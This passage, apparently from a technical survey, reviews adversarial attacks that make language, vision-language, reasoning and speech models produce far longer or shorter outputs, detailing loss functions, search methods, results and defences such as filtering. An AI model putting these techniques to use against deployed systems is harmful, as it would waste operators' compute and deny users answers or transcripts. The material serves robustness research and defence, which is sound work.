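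The first six models are the translators. H-NLP's outputs became about 28 times as long after one token edit, while FairSeq's grew by a third. A higher cap leaves more room for growth, but it cannot explain all the variation, because U-DL and FairSeq have the same cap and grew by different amounts. For LaMini-GPT and CodeGen, the delay rose far more than the length. Both are decoder-only models that continue the prompt, so the length counts may include the prompt, which would make the growth look smaller.

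A model can have a low average increase in output length and still not be robust in the worst case. The largest increase for FairSeq after one token edit was 770%, equivalent to growth from 23 tokens to the cap of 200. On AllenAI, the white-box search had more information, but the largest increase it found from a single edit was 175%, while a black-box token edit reached 1,233%, equivalent to growth from 15 tokens to 200.

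As a control, Feng and colleagues ran four methods designed to cause wrong translations. With one edit, these lengthened the translators' outputs by at most 19% on average, so making a translation wrong is not enough to lengthen it greatly. The *LLMEffiChecker* attacks worked slightly better with greedy decoding than with beam search, and at a temperature of 0.1 than at higher ones. Leaving the probability of the chosen tokens out of f weakened the attack in 20 of 27 comparisons.

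They also tried the black-box version on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 500 seed inputs. One token edit increased output length by 177% and response time by 157% on average, while one inserted character increased them by 26% and 20%. With a general-purpose model, some of this growth may be legitimate, since changing a word can change what the answer should be.

### Why so few edits were enough

Wang and colleagues' 2019 gradient search rarely succeeded, even though it changed at least nine tokens in a 30-token sentence. This is partly because it chose the positions at random, whereas *NMTSloth* first finds the most influential token. *NMTSloth* also compares candidates by the actual length of the output. Each candidate is already a real sentence, so *NMTSloth* doesn't need to convert blends of words into real words at the end, a step where the 2019 search did badly.

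Inserting a single character can also alter several tokens. If the insertion changes the number of tokens in the sentence, the 2019 perturbation set excludes the modified sentence.

The two lines of work also measure success differently. Wang and colleagues counted outputs of more than 100 tokens, while Feng and colleagues averaged percentage increases. A translation that grows from 20 tokens to 27 matches FairSeq's average increase but wouldn't be included in the 2019 count. The later studies used other translators and did not run the 2019 attack on them, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the better search. The difference in measures can't explain results as large as H-NLP's, but FairSeq's might well have looked like a near-failure by the 2019 measure.

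The nine models are small and old by present standards, and the edits worked less well on larger ones. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, ran *LLMEffiChecker* on seven fine-tuned language models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, sampling the outputs. On five, the edited inputs produced shorter outputs on average than ordinary prompts did. The average was slightly higher on Alpaca (193 tokens against 179) and much higher only on StableLM (688 against 388). The comparison is rough because the edits may not have started from the same ordinary prompts.

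Dong and colleagues suggest that newer models tolerate typing errors better, and that a typo can't produce an "unknown word" token when the tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into known pieces. These reasons explain the failure of character edits better than the failure of whole-word replacements, which their averages also include. Their own attack uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation again to lower the probability of EOS at every position, but it writes a whole prompt from scratch instead of editing an existing sentence.

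## How far can outputs of vision-language and reasoning models be lengthened?

A pixel can take many nearby values, so an attacker who changes a picture doesn't have to turn blended words back into real ones. A long output takes more computation on a vision-language model than on an older captioner. The vision-language model passes a picture through an image encoder and feeds the result to a language model, often with billions of parameters, which describes the picture or answers questions about it. Attacks on reasoning models must again change text, and most add tokens to the prompt instead of editing existing words.

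### Small changes to pictures

In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about an eighth of the largest change that Wang and colleagues tried on *Show and Tell*. They search for these changes with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, minimising a weighted sum of three losses.

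The first loss is the average probability of EOS over all steps of the current output.

The uncertainty loss measures how far the model's token probabilities are from equal at each step. Lowering this loss makes the model more likely to deviate from its usual caption. It also directly makes EOS less likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, equal probabilities would give EOS a chance of 1 in 32,000 at each step.

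The remaining loss is meant to make the tokens more varied. For every token, the network computes hidden states, lists of numbers that represent the token in context. Gao and colleagues stack these lists into a matrix and raise its nuclear norm, a smooth substitute for the number of independent directions in which the lists differ.

The uncertainty and variety losses serve the same purpose as the extra term Chen, Song and colleagues used on captioners, which lowered the logits of the words the model currently chose. Under random sampling, those words differ from run to run, so the attacker has no fixed list of words to target. On BLIP-2, the uncertainty loss alone raised the average caption length from 9 tokens to 140, compared with 119 for the EOS loss and 104 for the variety loss. All three together raised it to 227.

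In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep the same limit of 8 but focus on the points where an output is likely to end. They ran each model on 10,000 ordinary pictures, labelled every output word with its part of speech, and averaged the probability of EOS after each part of speech. EOS was much more likely after punctuation than after adjectives. Their loss multiplies the EOS probability at each step by a weight proportional to the average for the preceding word's part of speech. If the average were 2% after a full stop and 0.01% after an adjective, a step after a full stop would get 200 times the weight of a step after an adjective.

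Their other loss lowers the average size of the hidden states. This confines the states to a smaller region, which makes the output more repetitive until it loops. Gao and colleagues instead push the hidden states towards more variety, and the outputs also become longer.

The table gives average output lengths on photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image dataset. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, a cap of 512 tokens and nucleus sampling. Fu and colleagues used 200 photographs, a cap of 1,024 tokens and greedy decoding.

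| Attack | Model | Normal length | Attacked length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | BLIP | 10 | 319 | 31.8 |
| | BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 25.7 |
| | InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.2 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 7.1 |
| Fu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | 86 | 1,002 | 11.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 1,020 | 15.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 798 | 9.0 |
| | InternVL3-8B | 76 | 554 | 7.3 |

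Random noise of the same size barely changed these lengths. Gao and colleagues summarise their results as a 7.87-fold increase, which is the ratio between the averages over all four models. The ratios for individual models vary widely, and the two largest belong to models whose normal captions are about ten tokens long. Attacked outputs also tended to be either very long or short, which the averages do not show. Some of the short ones were apologies for being unable to describe the picture.

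The ratio of attacked to normal output length also depends heavily on the token cap. With caps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, BLIP-2's attacked outputs averaged 62, 109, 227 and 418 tokens, or between 41% and 48% of the cap. Its normal captions stayed at about 8 or 9 tokens, so the same method multiplied length by 8 at the smallest cap and by 51 at the largest.

The largest figure for any image attack, 367 times the normal length, also depends on a raised cap. It comes from ImageNet, where the average output rose from 63 tokens to 23,055. Fu and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a cap of 2,048 tokens, then ran the same images with higher caps. On MS-COCO, another image dataset, the average output was 100% of the cap at 2,048, about 88% at 8,000, 80% at 16,000 and 73% at 32,000. The share would have stayed at 100% if every output had looped forever, so some loops evidently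 end, though often only after thousands of tokens.

On 100 photographs with a cap of 1,024 tokens, plain EOS suppression with equal weights produced an average of 844 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Part-of-speech weights raised this to 927, the hidden-state loss to 964, and momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, to the full 1,024. Differences this close to the cap are hard to interpret. The hidden-state loss on its own raised the average from 68 to 562, so it can itself lengthen outputs.

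In the same paper, verbose images reached only 328 tokens on this model, far fewer than plain EOS suppression, which is surprising because the verbose-image method includes EOS suppression. Fu and colleagues ran each attack for 300 steps, while Gao and colleagues had used 1,000, so the verbose images may not have reached their full strength.

The longer descriptions were mostly inaccurate. On BLIP, the attack by Gao and colleagues raised the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 11% to 80%. The pictures from Fu and colleagues could also lengthen answers to unrelated questions. When the prompt asked for the largest ocean on Earth, the average answer grew from 18 tokens to 158, and the model often kept going after giving the correct answer. The same pictures produced 2,048 tokens with the question they were designed for, but rewording that question reduced the length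 to between 550 and 611 tokens.

Pictures made to lengthen one model's outputs worked unevenly on others. Those made for BLIP-2 raised MiniGPT-4's average to 297 tokens, close to the 321 from pictures made for MiniGPT-4 itself, but they raised BLIP's only from 10 to 15. Fu and colleagues found that pictures from two smaller models made Qwen2.5-VL-32B's outputs 1.83 and 1.50 times as long. In the first of these tests, random noise alone raised the average from 195 tokens to 231, which accounts for part of the gain. They also report increases of 23% for GPT-4o and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 photographs. These appear to be increases over verbose images, so they don't show how much longer the descriptions were than for clean photographs.

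An attacker has to reuse a verbose image to do much damage. Making one for BLIP-2 took 442 seconds and about 67,000 joules, and each use added about 306 joules to the victim's energy consumption. The attacker would have to submit the image about 220 times before the victim's extra energy use exceeded the energy spent making it.

### Text added to a prompt

Adding freely chosen text to a prompt is much less constrained than slightly altering a picture or editing one word. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token additions. The original question stays intact, but the model may treat the added text as part of the task.

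Reasoning models usually sample their outputs, which makes it harder to suppress EOS at every step, because EOS can be sampled even when another token is more likely. Under full sampling with a constant EOS probability, that probability would have to be no more than about 0.035% per step for an output to have an even chance of getting past 2,000 tokens.

The attacker also has to keep EOS improbable in texts that the model didn't generate during the search. Even if only two tokens are plausible at each step, 100 steps allow about 10³⁰ texts, and a loss computed on one of them may poorly predict how probable EOS is in the others. Nucleus sampling makes the attack somewhat easier, because it can exclude EOS when its probability is low.

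### Aiming for a long chain of reasoning

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, add 10 tokens after a question to push the model toward a long target answer. They first create this target by using an automatic prompt-writing tool to revise the instructions so that the model reasons at length. The target can have up to 3,000 tokens.

One loss raises the probability of this target text, but counts only the 1% of its tokens that depend most on the prompt. The model would write many of the others, such as "the", with or without the prompt. A second loss raises the probability of tokens that often start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait". The third lowers the probability of EOS and of the marker that ends the reasoning.

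Si and colleagues choose the 10 tokens with greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to shortlist replacements and then tests them, much as *NMTSloth* does. The search takes 1,000 steps for each question.

They tested two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama with 8 billion parameters and one based on Qwen with 7 billion. On 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, greedy decoding gave these averages:

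| Model | Reasoning | Final answer | Full output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, normal | 574 | 266 | 839 | 70% |
| Llama, attacked | 1,914 | 160 | 2,074 | 92% |
| Qwen, normal | 169 | 310 | 479 | 82% |
| Qwen, attacked | 1,531 | 193 | 1,724 | 88% |

The paper's main reported increase, 3 to 9 times, counts only the reasoning. The full outputs, which determine the cost, became 2.5 and 3.6 times as long on the two models. Accuracy rose on both, by 11 questions out of 50 on Llama, so some of the additional reasoning may have been useful. On ORCA, another set of mathematics problems, full outputs became 2.9 and 2.6 times as long while accuracy stayed within two percentage points of normal, which is stronger evidence that the extra tokens were wasted.

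### Starting with doubt

*Chatter Attack*, from November 2026, searches for a 20-token prefix that makes the model begin its reply with a short phrase suggesting that the problem needs more thought. Such phrases are easy to elicit because they are common in ordinary reasoning. It is also much easier to control a few opening tokens than the thousands in a long target output.

The opening phrase may have little influence after thousands of tokens, so two more losses are used to preserve its effect. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The attention loss makes the model draw more on the opening phrase just after words such as "wait", "but" and "however". The paper reports that in failed attacks, the model attended less to the phrase at these points late in the output. A model normally becomes more certain as it approaches its answer, so the entropy loss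 spreads probability over more tokens, as the uncertainty loss for pictures does.

On GSM8K with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average output rose from 424 tokens to 13,346, 31.5 times the normal length. The cap was 16,384 tokens, the temperature 0.6 and the nucleus threshold 0.95. The loss for the opening phrase accounted for most of the increase, giving 8,088 tokens on its own. Adding only the attention loss raised this to 9,282, and adding only the entropy loss raised it to 9,546.

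Other models were more resistant:

| Model | Normal length | Attacked length | Ratio | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 99.4% | 70.4% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 97.8% | 71.2% |

*Chatter Attack* attributes the lower accuracy mainly to outputs that reach the cap without a final answer. On gpt-oss, however, more than half of the additional wrong answers must have come from outputs that ended before the cap. Its attacked outputs averaged 1,980 tokens, so at most about 12% of them can have reached the 16,384-token cap, but accuracy fell by almost 27 percentage points. The prefix may have confused the model about the task. In one output shown in the paper, the model treats the prefix as a cipher to decode, although the question is a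 simple wage calculation.

The black-box version uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the prefixes already tried, then tries a new prefix that should score well or whose score is very uncertain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it lengthened the output to 7,847 tokens, 18.5 times the normal length, while random token swaps reached 1,532. It doesn't need the attacked model's gradients, but its losses use token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

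Less random decoding made the attack stronger. The average output was 8,356 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, 14,984 at 0.2 and 14,797 under greedy decoding. Allowing a longer prefix also helped, but with diminishing gains. Prefixes of 15, 20 and 30 tokens led to outputs of 9,555, 13,346 and 14,148 tokens, respectively.

In a simulated service that received 20 requests a minute, the wait for the first token doubled or tripled when 10% of the requests were attacks. Generation slowed from about 80 tokens a second to below 60.

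### A lower bound on the expected length

*Chatter Attack* also proves a theorem that connects a low EOS probability to a long output. Let B be the cap and M the number of tokens in the opening phrase. Suppose the model produces the phrase with probability P, and that afterwards the probability of EOS is never above q, whatever text the model has written so far. If N is the number of decoding steps, including the one that produces EOS, then

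E[N] ≥ P · ( M + (1 − (1 − q)ᴿ) / q ), where R = B − M.

After the phrase, the model continues at each step with probability at least 1 − q, so it is still generating after r more steps with probability at least (1 − q)ʳ. Summing (1 − q)ʳ from r = 0 to R − 1 gives the fraction in the formula, which is a lower bound on the expected number of further steps. The factor P comes from counting outputs without the phrase as having zero length.

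Take a 10-token phrase that the model produces 80% of the time, with a cap of 16,384:

| Highest EOS probability, q | Expected length is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 808 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,452 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,091 |

At first, the bound grows almost tenfold when EOS becomes ten times less likely. The gain then shrinks because the bound cannot exceed 80% of the cap, or about 13,107.

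To connect q with the losses, the paper uses an exact identity:

log(EOS probability) = (EOS logit − average logit) − entropy

Each logit in the average is weighted by its token's probability. If the difference in brackets stays the same, raising the entropy by 1 divides the EOS probability by about 2.7, which supports the entropy loss. For the attention loss, the paper assumes, without proof, that the difference falls in proportion to the attention on the opening phrase. It bases this assumption on the observed link between attention and successful attacks.

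The condition on q is very strong because it covers every unfinished text that the model could reach after the phrase. Once a model has given its final answer, EOS is usually almost certain to come next. If even one reachable text has an EOS probability of 0.99, then q must be at least 0.99, and the bound in the example falls to about 9 tokens. Attacked outputs often ended with a correct answer, so the model could probably reach such texts. The theorem gives a reason to expect the losses to work, but it doesn't predict the average of 13,346 tokens.

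### Searching with outputs alone

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, December 2025) presents a benchmark for attackers who see only the model's output and know how it splits text into tokens. It measures length by an over-generation factor, the number of tokens produced divided by the size of the model's context window. The window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. For a window of 4,096 tokens, an output of 8,192 has a factor of 2. The benchmark also reports latency and a stall rate for runs that get stuck.

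The simpler of its two attackers, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven English-like tokens. In each round, it keeps the best prompts, combines pairs of them and replaces some tokens at random. Each prompt's score is the output length, minus 2 for every prompt token and minus 5 for every token the output falls short of the cap, so the search strongly favours prompts that prevent EOS. With a cap of 4,000, a five-token prompt scores 1,000 − 10 − 15,000 = −14,010 if it produces 1,000 tokens and then EOS, and 3,990 if the output reaches the cap without EOS.

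The other attacker, RL-GOAL, is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write a prefix aimed at a requested output length. Its reward comes only after the victim model has finished, and depends mainly on how close the output came to that length.

On Microsoft's Phi-3, EOGen's over-generation factor averaged 1.39, and 25.2% of its trials reached a factor of at least 2. RL-GOAL averaged 2.70, and 64.3% of its trials reached at least 2. In 46% of RL-GOAL's trials, the model used up its token budget without stopping. The factors varied widely, with a spread of 1.14 for EOGen and 1.43 for RL-GOAL.

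These results concern a different kind of robustness, because EOGen's few words are the entire prompt and there is no original question, normal answer or small change to measure. In the benchmark, some very short prompts make Phi-3 generate text past its context window, where a model may behave differently than it did in training.

### Comparing the studies

The growth ratios are higher when normal outputs are short and caps are high, so the average output as a share of the cap is sometimes a better measure. The table uses the MS-COCO and GSM8K results.

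| Study | Allowed change | Cap | Decoding | Average output as share of cap | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 8 of 255 per pixel value | 512 | Nucleus sampling | 27–63% | Many invented objects |
| Fu and colleagues | 8 of 255 per pixel value | 1,024 | Greedy | 54–100% | Heavy repetition |
| Si and colleagues | 10 added tokens | 3,000 for target texts | Greedy and sampling | – | Accuracy higher than normal |
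| *Chatter Attack* | 20 added tokens | 16,384 | Nucleus sampling | 12–81% | Accuracy 23–29 points lower |

QwQ and gpt-oss used only 20% and 12% of the cap on output length on average, so the cap was not the main reason for their smaller ratios. The image attacks came closer to their caps, but those caps were 16 to 32 times lower.

Attacks can look much weaker when a competing group runs them. Si and colleagues report that their suffix made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning about 8 times as long on GSM8K, which would roughly triple the full output. When *Chatter Attack* ran the same method on that model with the same sampling settings, the full output grew only from 424 tokens to 546. Dong and colleagues' Engorgio method reached 569. Differences in question wording might explain part of the gap between the two papers' results, but neither paper resolves it.

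Si and colleagues also report that their suffixes lengthened the outputs of o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. *Chatter Attack* found that prefixes made for gpt-oss lengthened the outputs of OpenAI's o3 by 1.9 to 2.7 times, depending on the dataset. The model's recorded accuracy hardly changed, but it scored only 58% on GSM8K even without the attack, which is implausibly low for such easy problems and suggests a fault in the marking. Prefixes made for the 7-billion-parameter model lengthened DeepSeek-R1's output on GSM8K by only 24%, and the margins of error for the normal and attacked lengths overlap.

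The newest model in any of these studies is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Chatter Attack* ran its black-box search on it directly:

| Test | Normal length | Attacked length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 |

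Outputs for the easy problems grew by far the most in proportion to their original length, but the least in tokens. The attack added about 2,600 tokens to an average GSM8K answer and 9,300 to an average Terminal Bench task, so an attack on the harder task would cost the operator more.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only tested model close to the level of late-2026 models. Most of the others have between 3 and 32 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were once leading commercial models, but none of these studies tested the much stronger models their makers have since released. Newer models are not necessarily harder to attack. *Chatter Attack* exploits written reasoning, so it works less well on chat models that don't reason this way, and its effect on newer models may depend on how much of their reasoning they still write out.

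## Can a small change make the output too short?

An attacker who wants a short output needs EOS to have the highest logit at only one early step, because the output ends once the program picks EOS. Lengthening the output requires some other token to have a higher logit than EOS at every step.

The search is also simpler than in a lengthening attack, which optimizes a substitute for length that jumps whenever the model switches to a different word. The probability of EOS at the first step avoids these jumps because the model hasn't generated any words yet. If the input is a picture or a recording, this probability varies smoothly with the input, so an attacker can follow its gradient directly.

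However, EOS usually starts with a much lower score than the top token. In the "dogs bark" example, a shift of just over 0.2 at the third step is enough to lengthen the output. Shortening the output to "dogs" takes a shift of more than 2.5 at the second step, and emptying it takes a shift of more than 6.0 at the first.

Under full sampling, the model can emit EOS even when another token has a higher logit. If a change to the input raises the probability of EOS to 5% at every step, only about one output in 20 gets past 60 tokens.

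### Muting Whisper

In 2024, Raina and colleagues looked for a short sound that makes OpenAI's Whisper produce EOS as its first token. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, which is 10,240 samples, and no sample may exceed 0.02 in size, or 2% of full amplitude. The same sound has to work in front of any recording, so an attacker can prepare it before anyone speaks. If a is the sound, xⱼ is a training recording and ⊕ joins the two, the attacker maximises

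Σⱼ log P( first token = EOS | a ⊕ xⱼ )

The search needs Whisper's weights, which are public. It used 2,864 audiobook recordings and took 0.45 to 8.4 hours on an A100 GPU, depending on the model.

The study tested Whisper in four sizes, from 39 to 769 million parameters, each in an English-only and a multilingual version, with a different sound for each of the eight models. Depending on the model, the sound muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of 2,939 new recordings, and the average transcript length fell from about 18 words to at most 0.56. A random sound in the same position had no such effect. Whisper used beam search with five candidates, so the empty transcript had to score higher than longer ones.

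These success rates are lower bounds on the share of recordings an attacker could mute, because a sound tailored to one recording might work where the shared sound fails.

The sounds failed mostly on long recordings. For the multilingual medium model, transcripts of the recordings where the sounds failed averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the others. The attack still cut those 43 words to 25. For the smallest multilingual model, the averages without the attack were 75 and 18 words, but this comparison is based on only about a dozen failures.

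The sounds also muted at least 92% of recordings in three other English collections. They worked less reliably when Whisper was translating speech into English. The sound for the smallest model muted at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but the sound for the medium model muted 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones.

When Raina and colleagues tried their sounds on a different Whisper model, none of them muted any recordings. They explain this by comparing how the models represent tokens. Every model must learn the real pronunciation of an ordinary word, but the EOS token has no pronunciation, so the sound that triggers it is specific to each model.

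### Newer speech models

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on two models that connect a speech encoder to a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of recordings muted.

| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
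|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 s | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 s | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 s | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

The sound that was long enough to mute Whisper failed on both models, but one five times as long muted almost everything under greedy decoding. Ma and colleagues attribute Granite-Speech's resistance under beam search partly to a length penalty, which divides scores by length and so favours longer outputs. Suppose EOS has a probability of 0.6 at the first step, and the best word has 0.3 and leads to 18 more tokens at 0.9 each. Greedy decoding picks EOS and stops. In beam search, the empty candidate scores −0.51 and the full transcript scores −3.10. Dividing by length leaves the empty candidate at −0.51 but raises the transcript to −0.16, so the transcript wins.

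The average length understates the damage to Granite-Speech because the same sound made some transcripts too short and others too long. With the 3.2-second sound and beam search, the average fell only from 17.8 words to 16.2, although 46% of the transcripts were empty, so the rest must have averaged about 30 words. Ma and colleagues report that the model sometimes repeated phrases when the sound didn't fully mute it.

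A sound can also affect some speakers much more than others. One sound muted 92.2% of women's recordings on Qwen2-Audio and 14.7% of men's. Another sound muted 85.4% of English recordings and no French ones. A test on only the less affected speakers could miss such an attack almost entirely.

The Whisper study added its sounds to digital files. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, also played theirs through loudspeakers. They used sounds of about one second to try to make 13 open speech models produce false transcripts instead of empty ones. The sounds forced a chosen transcript 93.4% of the time in digital tests and 89.5% over the air. The length of a forced transcript doesn't depend on what the speaker said, so it can be too short without being empty. Some of the models assign text to slices of audio and don't need EOS to stop, so removing EOS would not prevent this kind of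 attack.

### Defences against muting

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that muting sounds still worked on two small English-only Whisper models at a quarter of the original amplitude limit. They also tried a looser objective that raises the probability of EOS at each of the first few steps. Its benefit is unclear, because one of their tables shows it muting 97.9% of recordings on the smallest model, up from 80.4%, while another shows it muting none.

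Their most promising defence was a filter that removes high frequencies. It worked best with a cut-off between 6.5 and 7 kHz, while a compression method used in telephony had no effect. The evidence is weak because they tested only the smallest model, mostly with single runs, and the attack was not designed to get past the filter. Since gradients can pass through such a filter, an attacker who knows about it could include it in the search.

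Because muting sounds do not transfer between models, a defender could run several models and compare their transcripts, though this would take more computation. But an attacker can train one sound against several models. Raina and colleagues trained one on three English-only models, and it muted 98.4% of recordings on the smallest and 99.1% on the next, but none on the third. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) describes a more general defence, which recovered some of Whisper's resistance to adversarial noise but gave a word error rate of 9% on clean audiobook speech. That study did not test muting sounds.

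### Ending a language model's output early

A reasoning model can stop too soon by producing EOS before it has answered, or by producing the marker that ends its reasoning and then answering without enough reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Copy to Think*, tried to cause both failures with text hidden in code. Reasoning models often copy names from the code they are analysing, so the attacker replaces a function's name with a string chosen to make the model stop just after copying it.

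The experiments used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one 35-line program. In the easiest version, the search could change the copied string in the model's reasoning without changing it in the code. Both kinds of early stop succeeded in that version, but a real attacker can't edit the model's reasoning. Both failed when the same string had to appear in the reasoning and the code.

According to the abstract, the effects that the method "reliably induces" include premature termination, but the results support this only for the unrealistic version. Li and colleagues didn't run the versions meant to work across many prompts because they estimated that these would take 80 days or more than 8,000 days of computing.

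The same search did succeed in the harder version when the target was endless repetition or an unjustified refusal. A refusal is usually much shorter than an analysis, so an attacker may be able to shorten the output without forcing EOS directly. After "I'm sorry", the model can finish a short reply normally, whereas EOS is probably very unlikely just after a function name in the middle of a sentence. But failed searches on a single small model don't show that early stops are impossible.

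### Failures on ordinary recordings

Speech recognisers can produce far too much or too little text even without an attacker. In *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder-decoder model on audiobooks and ran it on 39,323 clips of British conversation, none longer than 15 seconds. The model produced at least 200 characters for 170 clips (0.4%), and some outputs exceeded 100 characters per second of speech. The decoder's attention kept returning to the same stretch of audio. An older type of recogniser that moves through the audio in order produced no such outputs.

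Changing the beam width between 1 and 16 didn't help, but removing the correction that favours longer candidates reduced the 170 cases to 11. This suggests that stopping earlier was often more probable overall, even though another token was more probable than EOS at each step. However, removing the correction also raised the error rate on ordinary audiobook speech from 4.7% to 6.7%. Cutting outputs at 1.3 times the correct length predicted by a separate model worked better, leaving 10 cases without raising the audiobook error rate. Cutting can't restore missing words, so it doesn't help when outputs are too short.

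Long recordings often made the transcript too short. *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition* (Chiu, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested an attention-based model, trained on clips of at most 17 seconds, on YouTube videos of 2 to 9 minutes. The model's word error rate was 67.1%, of which 63.2 percentage points were missing words. Either stopping early or skipping parts of the audio would cause this, and the error counts don't distinguish the two. Splitting the audio into overlapping 8-second pieces lowered the error rate to 11.7%.

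A model with a different design did even worse, leaving out 99.5% of the words in YouTube videos after being trained on audiobooks (Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020, *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*). As this type of model moves through the audio, it can output a "blank", which adds no text. On unfamiliar audio, the model assigned too much probability to blanks, and candidates with little or no text displaced the correct ones during beam search. Splitting the audio reduced the missing words to 3.6%. This failure doesn't show how close EOS is to being selected, because the model writes too little without stopping early.

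### The most probable output is often empty

Stahlberg and Byrne's exhaustive search result also held for three translation models that differed from the original in design or size. The empty translation was the most probable output of these models for 26% to 48% of sentences. For the original model, this was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured the probability of EOS at the first step. They also counted how often a search with a very wide beam of 512 candidates returned an empty translation, using 200 sentences for each language pair. They then trained new versions with a separate EOS token for each output length.

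| Translation | First-step EOS probability | Empty outputs | Empty outputs with separate EOS tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 1 in 12,000 | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| English to German | 1 in 16,000 | 52.5% | 2.0% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 1 in 130,000 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese to Japanese | 1 in 160,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

At the first step, EOS has a probability of 1 in 12,000, far below that of the best word. If the best word has a probability of 50%, the continuation margin is about 8.7, and an attacker would have to remove all of it to make greedy decoding stop there. But the empty translation has a total log-probability of −9.41, while a correct German-English translation loses about 0.51 per token, so a correct translation longer than about 18 tokens scores lower than the empty one.

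Shi and colleagues identify two causes of the high probability that models assign to empty translations. Label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfidence, makes each correct token less probable. The models also use the same end-of-sequence (EOS) token after sentences of every length, so its high probability at the usual endings partly carries over to the first step. With separate EOS tokens for different lengths, the token for an empty translation never occurs in training, and its first-step probability fell to about 1 in 20 trillion for German to English.

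Language models show the same pattern. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found that LLaMA-7B's most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The share was 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further on full replies.

They argue that this can happen even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Suppose a paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a tiny fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs. Each good abstract has a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a bad output becomes the most probable one once the fraction of bad examples exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Even then, sampling would almost never produce a bad output. The most probable output being empty is therefore poor evidence that a small input change can make the model stop at once. The first-step margin measures this much more directly.

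### A minimum length needs its own proof

An empty output satisfies any maximum length, so all of the muted Whisper transcripts would pass a check on maximum length alone, as would every output of a recogniser that never writes a word. Ruling this out requires a minimum length m and a separate proof that ℓ(x′) ≥ m for every x′ in S.

A proof of a maximum length K must show that, for every allowed input, greedy decoding chooses EOS at least once in the first K + 1 steps. A proof of a minimum length m must show that the continuation margin stays positive through the first m steps for every allowed input. If m = 1, the proof only has to cover the first step, before any text is generated. For a larger m, it also has to cover every partial output that the allowed inputs can produce before step m.

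A minimum of one word would catch a recording whose transcript became empty, but not one whose transcript fell from 43 words to 25. A useful minimum therefore has to depend on the original input, and it should be zero for a recording of silence.

The program could also enforce a minimum length by blocking EOS for the first m steps, but the output could still leave out much of the content. Stahlberg and Byrne tried this in their exhaustive search, requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence. For many sentences, the most probable translation was then only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source.

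## Why is a maximum length not enough?

A length cap is a counter outside the model, so a cap of K ends generation within K steps on every input, whatever the logits are. This guarantee requires no proof about the network.

If an allowed input makes the output longer than the specification permits, a cap cuts the output off but doesn't make it correct. A translation that keeps repeating "names" is still wrong if it stops after 100 tokens instead of 500, and a reasoning model that reaches the cap too early gives the user no answer. A cap also doesn't prevent outputs that are too short.

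### Length caps in practice

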